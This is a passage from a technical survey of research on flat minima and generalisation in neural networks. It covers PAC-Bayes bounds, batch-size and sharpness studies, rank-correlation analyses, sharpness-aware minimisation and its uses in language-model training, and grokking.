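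Maurer (2025) proves a result closer to a guarantee, for an algorithm that picks a solution at random and favours those with low training error. With high probability, the chosen solution has lower generalisation error when the solutions with similar or smaller training error occupy a larger prior volume. Maurer takes this as support for the benefit of flat minima, but the volume includes solutions anywhere in parameter space, so a sharp solution gets the same guarantee as a flat one with the same training error. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021) similarly reports that a function's total prior probability tracks test error even after rescaling has made local flatness uninformative.

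### A bound on the error

PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", uses the KL divergence to limit the error on new data. The prior P is a distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing the training data. The posterior Q is any distribution over weights that one chooses afterwards, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. Let R̂(Q) be the average training error of networks with weights drawn from Q, and R(Q) their average expected error on new data, with errors measured from 0 to 1. In the form given by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, David McAllester's theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every Q satisfies

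R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

If Q is the same as P, the training data had no influence on the choice of networks, and the networks' training error is a fair estimate of their error on new data. The KL divergence measures how far the data have moved Q from P. The larger it is, the larger the gap the bound allows between training error and error on new data.

To apply this to a trained network, let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ*, with standard deviation σ for every weight. Let P be a Gaussian of the same width centred on some other point θ0. Then

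KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ* − θ0‖² / (2σ²)

Suppose the squared distance is 100, there are 50,000 training examples, and δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence. With σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the square root is about 0.22. Halving the width σ to 0.05 raises the divergence to 20,000 and the square root to about 0.45, so the bound allows a gap twice as large.

A large σ gives a good bound only if noise of that size raises the training loss very little. The noise raises the average training loss by about ½σ²·tr(H) (see the section on measuring flatness), so a flatter minimum allows a larger σ. The table gives the whole bound for two minima with zero training loss, one with a trace of 4 and the other with a trace of 100, assuming a quadratic loss that stays between 0 and 1.

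| Width of Q | Trace 4 | Trace 100 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.22 = 0.24 | 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72 |
| σ = 0.05 | 0.005 + 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.125 + 0.45 = 0.57 |

The sharper minimum does better with the narrower Q, but its bound is still more than twice the best bound at the flatter one.

The distance from θ0 matters as much as the width. If the sharper minimum were half as far from θ0, the square-root term at σ = 0.05 would be only 0.22, and the bound would fall to about 0.35. This distance cannot be measured from the loss around θ*, so two minima with identical surroundings can have very different bounds. A PAC-Bayes argument is therefore not a local analysis in the sense defined at the start.

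Rescaling also changes the bound. With θ0 at the origin and σ = 0.1, the KL divergence in the two-weight model is 100 at (1, 1) and about 5,000 at (10, 0.1), although both compute the same function. Both bounds are valid, but the second is needlessly loose. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) therefore search for the rescaling of P and Q that gives the smallest divergence. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound.

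### From 16% to 2%

For years, bounds of this sort were vacuous for large networks, meaning that they allowed an error rate above 100%. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. The networks had about 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

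They first trained each network with SGD. Starting from that solution, they adjusted the centre of Q and a separate width for each weight to minimise the bound. This amounts to searching for a large region of low training error around the SGD solution. They centred P on the random weights from which training had started, so the distance in the KL divergence was roughly how far training had moved the weights. They picked the best width for P from a list fixed in advance, so the choice loosened the bound only slightly.

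The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The networks with weights drawn from Q had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%, and the original SGD networks had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained one of the networks on random labels, the KL divergence rose from 5,144 to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. This bound therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, which capacity does not. But the divergence combines distance and width, so the result does not show how much of the difference is due to flatness.

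Recent bounds are much tighter. Bazinet and colleagues report PAC-Bayes bounds, at 99% confidence, of 2.28% on the full ten-digit MNIST task and 14.04% on CIFAR-10, for networks with random weights whose test errors were 0.82% and 11.33%. Flatness contributes little to these bounds. The researchers first trained an ordinary network on 20% of the MNIST training images, or 60% to 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and only then introduced distributions over the weights and trained these on the remaining data. The final KL divergences were below 5, compared with more than 5,000 in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments. Nearly all the learning happened before the prior was fixed, so the remaining images served almost as a test set.

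Bazinet and colleagues also bound the error of ordinary networks trained on all the data, by measuring how often the ordinary and certified networks disagree on extra unlabelled images. The bounds are 4.83% on MNIST and 28.13% on CIFAR-10, where the actual test errors were 0.50% and 5.84%.

For language models, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights are often vacuous. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid this for models with billions of parameters by bounding only the effect of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They compress the change in the weights to a very short description, sometimes with a method that can reduce it to a single trainable number. Their bounds guarantee accuracy within 6–11% of what they measured. The penalty depends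 on the number of bits in the compressed change, not on curvature, so the description-length argument can succeed without flat minima.

### What a bound explains

A non-vacuous bound gives a reason why certain networks predict well. They fit the training data, and a prior chosen without those data already gave enough probability to networks like them. A test set usually gives a tighter estimate of the error than a bound does, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) observes of the best current bounds, but it doesn't explain the result.

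The bound holds for any Q, however it is found, so it cannot explain why SGD arrives at a solution with a wide region of low loss around it. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether SGD must find such regions under natural conditions. Strictly, their bound applies to networks with weights drawn from Q, not to the single network that SGD returned, though in their experiments that network lay well inside the region.

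The main limitation is that the bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a sharp solution with a large bound may still predict well. A smaller bound also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error. Among Dziugaite and Roy's six networks trained on real labels, the one with the smallest bound (16.1%) tied for the highest test error after SGD (1.8%), while the one with the lowest test error (1.3%) had a bound of 20.1%.

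## Whether flatness goes with good generalisation in trained networks

An upper bound on the error does not show whether flatter networks predict better, so researchers have trained many networks, measured their sharpness and compared their errors on new data. The answer depends heavily on how the networks in a comparison differ.

### Large and small batches

Nitish Keskar and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data, and ran each configuration from five random starting points. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w_i move by up to 0.001·(|w_i| + 1) and searched for the combination of moves that raised the training loss most. On their scale, a sharpness of 100 means that a loss near zero rose by about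 1.

| Network and data | Test accuracy (%): small batch | Test accuracy (%): large batch | Sharpness: small batch | Sharpness: large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925 |
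| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper solutions and lower test accuracy in all six cases, although training accuracy was above 98% throughout. But larger increases in sharpness did not always come with larger drops in test accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose by a factor of only 9 and test accuracy fell by 3 points.

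Batch size changes more than sharpness, since the small-batch solutions were also 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as the large-batch ones. All six networks used batch normalisation, so some of the difference in sharpness may come only from the size of the weights, as in Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiments.

In one of the paper's own experiments, Keskar and colleagues added rotated, shifted and mirrored images to the training data, and large batches then did about as well as small ones. The deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, yet its large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 469, far above the small-batch values in the table.

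Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large batches generalise worse because they allow fewer updates. A run with batches of 4,096 makes a thirty-second as many updates per pass through the data as a run with batches of 128. A ResNet44 on CIFAR-10 reached a validation accuracy of 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. Hoffer and colleagues closed this gap in three steps.

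1. They raised the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which brought accuracy to 89.30%.
2. They computed the statistics for batch normalisation on groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch, which brought it to 90.50%.
3. They lengthened training until the number of updates matched the small-batch run, which brought it to 93.07%.

Across six networks, three of them from Keskar and colleagues' study, the final accuracy ranged from 0.13 points below the small-batch result to 1.95 points above it. The 2021 survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* describes a similar result on ImageNet, where adjusting the step size allowed batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy.

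Networks trained with large batches therefore do not have to generalise badly. This result does not refute the link with flatness, because Hoffer and colleagues reported no sharpness measurements. They suspected that the extra updates let the weights move far enough to reach flatter minima.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Larger studies usually report Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the sharper one also has the larger error:

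τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

A value of 1 means that the sharper network always generalises worse, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the sharper network always generalises better.

The value of τ depends on what the researchers varied. Suppose three networks, trained without data augmentation at successively smaller step sizes, have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. Three more, trained with augmentation at the same step sizes, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 5%, 6% and 7%. Varying only the step size gives τ = 1, while varying only the augmentation gives τ = −1. Over all six networks, the sharper network has the higher error in 6 pairs and the lower error in 9, so τ = −0.2.

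Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to control for this. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values of seven hyperparameters, and stopped each run at the same training loss. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, the study covered more than 10,000 networks. They compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap. For each measure, they computed the overall τ and also the average τ across groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter.

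The average matters because a measure can get a respectable overall τ for a trivial reason. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth but orders networks of equal depth at random. Its overall τ would be 0.362, but its average would be only 0.11.

Sharpness measures did best overall. The table shows two, both based on how large a change to the weights can be while the training error stays within 10%, even in the worst case. One limits every weight's change equally, and the other scales the limit to the size of the weight. The last column ranks networks by the hyperparameter itself, in the order researchers expected beforehand. For example, they expected a larger step size to give a smaller generalisation gap.

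| What varied | Sharpness, equal limits | Sharpness, scaled limits | The hyperparameter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Step size | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Average of the above | 0.40 | 0.52 | |
| All pairs together | 0.40 | 0.48 | |

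In the best evidence linking flatness to good generalisation in ordinary image classifiers, higher scaled sharpness went with worse generalisation whichever hyperparameter was varied, while many measures based on the norm of the weights correlated the other way. But for step size, batch size and weight decay, sharpness predicted generalisation little or no better than the hyperparameter alone. The results therefore don't show whether step size improves generalisation by flattening the solution or has the two effects separately.

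In a second test, Jiang and colleagues measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger generalisation gap, once up to two of the hyperparameters are known. In the least favourable case, scaled sharpness removed about 5% of that uncertainty. This was a small reduction, but larger than that of any norm measure they reported.

### A standard of never failing

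In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to judging measures by any average, arguing that a theory that explains generalisation should not consistently predict the wrong direction for a particular change, even if it does well on average. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested 24 measures based on those of Jiang and colleagues. Each test compared two settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, with ten random seeds for each. They discarded comparisons if the difference in error could not be distinguished from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

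Each of the 24 measures picked the wrong network every time in at least one comparison. One flatness measure with scaled perturbations often worked when depth rose from three to four layers but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Almost all the settings in which it failed involved CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks over-fitted badly. But most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data.

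This standard is very strict. If several things affect generalisation, even a real cause will predict the wrong change in generalisation when another cause changes more. The study by Dziugaite and colleagues is therefore good evidence that none of these measures explains generalisation by itself, but flatness could still be one of several influences.

### The largest eigenvalue

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) looked for standard changes to training that alter sharpness and accuracy separately. They mainly trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy and measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

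With batches of 100, larger step sizes lowered the eigenvalue and improved test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, they still lowered the eigenvalue, but beyond some point accuracy stopped improving. The eigenvalue in the large-batch runs was close to 2/η, as expected at the edge of stability, where it is largely determined by the step size η.

In other runs, a network trained with a step size of 0.025 and batches of 500 had a smaller eigenvalue than one trained with a step size of 0.005 and batches of 100, but about the same accuracy. Dropout also lowered the eigenvalue in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, but dropping 70% of the units gave a flatter and less accurate network than dropping 10%. Batch normalisation changed accuracy while leaving the eigenvalue almost the same at most step sizes. SAM, a method designed to find flat solutions, lowered the eigenvalue at every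 batch size, but without batch normalisation it improved accuracy only when batches were small.

Ordinary training produced these counterexamples, so they are realistic, unlike the rescaled networks of Dinh and colleagues. But they concern only one measure of flatness, the largest eigenvalue. Some small-batch and large-batch networks had similar largest eigenvalues but very different accuracy, and they may have differed in trace, which small batches limit more strictly. Kaur and colleagues did not measure the trace and say their conclusions may not apply to it.

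Other studies of the largest eigenvalue also disagree. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, confirmed that larger batches raised this eigenvalue in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. But regularised versions of the network tended to have larger eigenvalues and generalise better. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) used the eigenvalue to choose when to stop training a ResNet20. The flattest weights were 55.4% accurate on a dataset other than the one used for training, compared with 56.9% for weights chosen by another property of the Hessian.

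By contrast, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) found that an upper bound on the largest Hessian eigenvalue was associated with test performance. About 90% of the solutions had small bounds, and those with very large bounds had badly distorted decision boundaries. If a few extreme solutions account for the association, it could be real but not help rank the other networks by test performance.

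Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found a clearer relation with a different measure. They studied networks trained to classify images that someone has altered slightly to fool them. Across many training methods on CIFAR-10, the networks with the lowest loss on altered test images also had the smallest rise in loss when their weights were changed at random, in proportion to the size of each layer's weights. The largest eigenvalue showed no such relation. But they measured flatness on test images, so their result does not establish that the shape of the training loss predicts performance on new images.

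### Transformers and shifted data

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness, which does not change when the layers are rescaled, on larger and newer networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training points.

Networks differ in confidence, and this affects their sharpness. Multiplying all the outputs of an accurate classifier by a large number leaves its answers unchanged but lowers both its cross-entropy loss and its sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed a normalised version of sharpness, in which every network's outputs have the same overall size.

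They studied 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, 72 versions of the image model CLIP, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. The table gives τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error, so a positive value is evidence that flatness goes with good generalisation. The shifted data are unusually hard-to-classify photographs for the ImageNet models, sentences on which simple word-matching fails for BERT, and corrupted images for the CIFAR-10 models.

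| Networks | Ordinary test data: normalised | Ordinary test data: not normalised | Shifted data: normalised | Shifted data: not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 | −0.23 | −0.63 |

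Most of these correlations were close to zero or negative, and normalising the outputs reversed the sign for the ResNets. Other versions of the measure sometimes did better. For the vision transformers trained on ImageNet, normalised average-case sharpness had correlations of 0.42 to 0.46 with ordinary test error, depending on the size of the perturbation. But for similar networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, its correlations were −0.11 to −0.25.

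The ImageNet networks had not reached a minimum of the training loss, so the slope may have dominated their worst-case sharpness. This was one reason Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which the networks fitted almost all the training data. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error. The relation did not hold across networks trained with different augmentation, much as in the six-network example above. The small vision transformers showed no strong positive relation even among networks trained with the same augmentation.

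Step size helps to explain the negative results for CLIP. Larger steps led to flatter solutions, but they also moved the weights further from those CLIP had learned from a far larger and more varied collection of images, which made the network worse on shifted data. In training from scratch, large steps often help. Flatness can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, because larger steps lead to flatter solutions in both.

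### Which flatness suits which data

A small model shows why no single sharpness measure is likely to work everywhere. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and each weight is a product of two parameters, β_i = u_i·v_i, as in the two-weight model. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with suitably scaled perturbations and a simplifying assumption about the inputs, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |β_i| and worst-case sharpness is the largest |β_i|.

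The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) have an average-case sharpness of 1 (their sum) and a worst-case sharpness of 1 (the largest weight). For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), these values are 2 and 0.5, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case measure and the second by the worst-case measure. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter for the true answer, but a small maximum is a better one if all the inputs matter about equally. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing something about the data that can't be learned from the curvature.

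If the assumption about the inputs held exactly, only one set of weights would fit, so the formulas are approximate when there are many solutions. But in 200 trained models where only 10% of the true weights were non-zero, the average-case measure closely followed the sum of the |β_i| and had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. In some of these comparisons, the worst-case measure ranked the models in the opposite order.

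### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared ordinary networks with ones trained using weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, using the same random seeds in each condition. They measured flatness in three ways, including relative flatness and another measure that layer-wise rescaling doesn't change.

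The regularised networks were often sharper, yet they often generalised better, withstood corrupted images better and gave more reliable confidence estimates. Among the networks without regularisation, flatter solutions had smaller generalisation gaps. Among those trained with both augmentation and SAM, there was no such relation. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

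They suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They trained networks on artificial two-class problems and found that moving the classes closer together made the solutions sharper, because the boundary between the classes had to be more precise. The networks could still classify new points perfectly.

Confidence may account for some of the difference in the image experiments. Under cross-entropy loss, sharpness falls as a network becomes more certain of its answers on the training images. Regularisation often keeps a network from becoming very certain, so a regularised network would look sharper at the end of training.

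### Language models

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared language models with the same pretraining loss, which most other comparisons do not hold constant. The models still differed in how well they did on later tasks, and the flatter ones tended to do better. Pretraining loss could not explain the difference, so the result supports a link between flatness and good generalisation. The paper also gives theoretical cases in which a preference for flatness determines later performance.

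However, the experiments used simplified datasets because of limited computing power, and the later tasks used the same kind of data as pretraining. The experiments also measured how useful a model is for a new task, not the gap between training and test error. It is therefore uncertain how far the result applies to large models trained on ordinary text. In the BERT fine-tuning experiments, flatness was almost useless for distinguishing between models.

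### What the comparisons have in common

Flatter networks tend to generalise better when the networks share an architecture, a dataset and a form of regularisation, and differ mainly in step size or batch size. This holds for small-batch image classifiers, the ResNets trained with the same augmentation and many of Jiang and colleagues' groups. The link weakens or reverses when the networks use different kinds of regularisation, when some start from pretrained weights and others do not, and when they are tested on shifted data. If step size and gradient noise affect both sharpness and accuracy, we would expect much the same pattern even if sharpness itself had no effect on accuracy.

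Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed removes this difficulty, but the evidence from such comparisons is limited. The 50 BERT models had the same hyperparameters and nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. They came from a set of 100 models whose accuracy on one type of shifted sentence ranged from 5% to 55%, yet the flatter models did no better. In Bennett's 100 MNIST networks, which also shared their architecture and training, flatness correlated weakly with better generalisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter solutions did better across seeds under some training conditions but not others.

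All these studies compare solutions that standard training finds, which may be too similar to test the original idea. Even if flatness cannot rank these solutions, it could still separate them from the much worse ones that also fit the training data. Damian, Ma and Lee's label noise experiment was one of the few to start from a very bad solution. Its result fits this possibility, but the label noise could also have improved the network in other ways.

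## What happens when training is made to seek flatness

In most of the comparisons so far, a third factor such as step size could have made networks both flat and accurate. To rule this out, researchers can intervene by adding a push towards flatness to some training runs, keeping the network, data and other settings the same, and comparing the errors. Because the researchers choose which runs get the push, no hidden factor can determine both that choice and the errors.

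Pushing training towards flatness may also change other things. If it lowers the error, it must have changed the function the model computes, possibly for reasons unrelated to curvature.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the most widely used method for seeking flatness. SAM tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w, rather than the loss at w itself. The paper motivates this with a bound on the error on new data, which is the highest nearby loss plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

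Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so SAM estimates it with one extra gradient. Each update has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch at w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w′ = w + ρ·g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at w′.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary step with the gradient from w′, so that w becomes w − η∇L(w′).

The exact gradient of the loss at w′ would include another term, because w′ depends on w. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save time, and in an initial experiment, keeping it made the results worse. The radius ρ is the only new setting. They tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found 0.05 a solid default. Computing two gradients per update roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

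In the two-weight model, suppose SAM starts at (2, 0.51), beside a minimum of sharpness 4.25, with ρ = η = 0.1. The gradient there is only about (0.01, 0.04). SAM first moves uphill by 0.1 to (2.02, 0.61), where the gradient is about (0.14, 0.46). It then applies this larger gradient at the starting point, which takes the weights to (1.99, 0.46), on the other side of the valley. The uphill move has length ρ however small the gradient is, so SAM keeps jumping across the valley, and each jump makes the weights slightly more equal.

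After 1,000 updates, w1² − w2² has fallen from 3.7 to about 0.3, and the sharpness is close to 2, its lowest possible value. Gradient descent with the same step size would have stayed near (2, 0.5). As with label noise, becoming flatter does not make the network more accurate. The jumping never stops. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) describes this limitation.

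### The original gains

Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training on standard image datasets. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 100 passes through the data | 22.9 | 22.5 |
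| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 400 passes | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, 400 passes | 20.9 | 18.4 |

The extra computation does not explain these gains. On CIFAR, ordinary training was run for as many passes as SAM and for twice as many, and the table gives the better result. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with SAM for 200 passes had an error of 21.4%, compared with 22.3% after 400 ordinary passes. The gain was smallest for the PyramidNet, which already used strong regularisation.

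SAM also made the solutions flatter. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. This is better evidence that flatness improves accuracy than a correlation between step size and accuracy, but SAM changes several other things that could improve accuracy.

### Other ways SAM could help

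SAM also penalises large gradients. For a small radius ρ, the loss at the perturbed weights w′ is about L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so the penalty applies throughout training, including long before the network reaches a minimum. Geiping and colleagues also improved their full-batch networks with an explicit gradient penalty, alongside other changes.

SAM's largest gains come when some training labels are wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels and tested the networks on correctly labelled images. Ordinary SGD reached 26.2% accuracy and SAM 77.9%. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) investigates this by splitting each example's gradient into two factors: how the loss changes with the network's output, and how the output changes with the weights.

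SAM's perturbation can affect both how the loss changes with the network's output and how the output changes with the weights. When it affects only the first, it gives some examples more weight. Correctly labelled examples then keep influencing training after the network has fitted them, so the network learns the wrong labels more slowly. But in nonlinear networks, most of the benefit comes from perturbing the second, which alone gives almost the same accuracy as full SAM. These experiments measure accuracy with early stopping, so the flatness of a final minimum cannot be the whole explanation.

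SAM can also act directly on the features a network learns. If the last layer multiplies a feature vector h by weights v, and e is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the output, then the gradient for v is e·h. SAM's uphill move therefore adds a multiple of e·h to v, which adds a term proportional to |e|·h to the gradient that reaches the features. During descent, this term shrinks the features, most strongly on examples with large errors. A network with smaller features may well generalise differently, even if the curvature is the same.

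There is also some doubt about which kind of flatness SAM seeks. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, 2022) points out that SAM's stated objective, practical algorithm and theoretical guarantee involve three different notions of sharpness. The algorithm is derived from the objective through two approximations. Each is misleading by itself, but with full-batch gradients they happen to give the right answer together. According to the summary of this work in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue, while SAM with batches of one is thought to lower the trace.

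Foret and colleagues found that SAM worked better when they computed the uphill move separately on small groups of examples. Sharpness measured on small groups also predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness measured on the whole training set. Kaur and colleagues found that SAM can lower the largest eigenvalue without improving accuracy. These findings are hard to explain if the flatness of the full training loss is what matters.

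### Stalling away from a minimum

A single gradient can be a poor guide to the nearby point with the highest loss. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) plots the loss around the weights w during training and finds that the gradient at w′, one uphill step away, points towards the high-loss region better than the gradient at w, but still only roughly. In its example, the direction is worse after two uphill steps than after one.

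With a large radius, the estimate can fail completely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to points that are not minima of the training loss. This happens when the gradient is zero at w′ but not at w.

For example, the loss 1 − cos x has minima at 0 and 2π, with a peak between them at π. If the radius is 4 and x is 2π − 4 (about 2.28), the uphill move goes over the peak and lands on the minimum at 2π. The gradient there is zero, so SAM leaves x where it is, although the loss at x is 1.65. If x starts slightly to either side and the step size is small, SAM brings it back to 2.28.

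The paper also reports such stalling in neural networks, which may help explain why SAM does badly when ρ is large. Starting with a short period of ordinary SGD made stalling less likely. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) had earlier proved that a form of SAM converges under certain conditions on the loss. But a key step in the proof uses an uphill move that is proportional to the gradient and so shrinks near a minimum, while SAM's usual uphill move always has length ρ.

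### Language models in 2026

Researchers now apply SAM at several stages of language-model training, often for purposes other than reducing error on new data from the same source. Watts and colleagues use it to reduce forgetting, which they measure in their smaller models as the rise in pretraining loss after later training on another task. If that later training moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. Flatness is directly relevant here because the later training moves the weights, and SAM reduces the curvature of the same loss used to measure forgetting.

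One study compared sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or slightly worse. But when a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned to the same loss on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW. The advantage remained between models with equal pretraining loss, so it was not simply a result of SAM learning more slowly.

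SAM also helped when they used it only late in training. They took OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and trained it on 50 billion more. They measured forgetting in these models by the drop in benchmark scores. Compared with the standard recipe, SAM reduced it by 31% after later training on mathematics, and by 40% after they stored the weights with only 4 bits each.

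Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, apply SAM to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Full SAM ran out of memory on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, even with one example per batch on each of their two processors, so they perturbed only the output layer. This added 2–3% to the training time. On Arena-Hard, a test in which another model judges the answers, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, though the trace of its Hessian fell by only 11%. They attribute the improvement mainly to SAM counteracting a side effect of preference training, in which the preferred answers become less likely.

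Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make a model rely on a few familiar solutions. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses SAM on every fifth or tenth update to preserve variety. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while the share solved on a single attempt fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. These averages come from three runs, and their 95% intervals overlap, but the 256-attempt average rose in all six combinations of two models and three training methods. Kim and colleagues also centred the gradients and varied the radius with problem difficulty, so SAM may not account for the whole gain.

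### Grokking as a test

In grokking, a network may do badly on new examples for thousands of passes after memorising its training data, and then improve quickly. If flatness drives this change, making the network flatter should bring it about, and preventing flatness should delay it.

Han and colleagues argue that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of all the sums in modular addition, where each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number. Their measure of relative flatness, which is lower for flatter solutions, stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply around the time it began to generalise. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their average, began earlier. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, networks generalised just as well when the researchers prevented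 this clustering.

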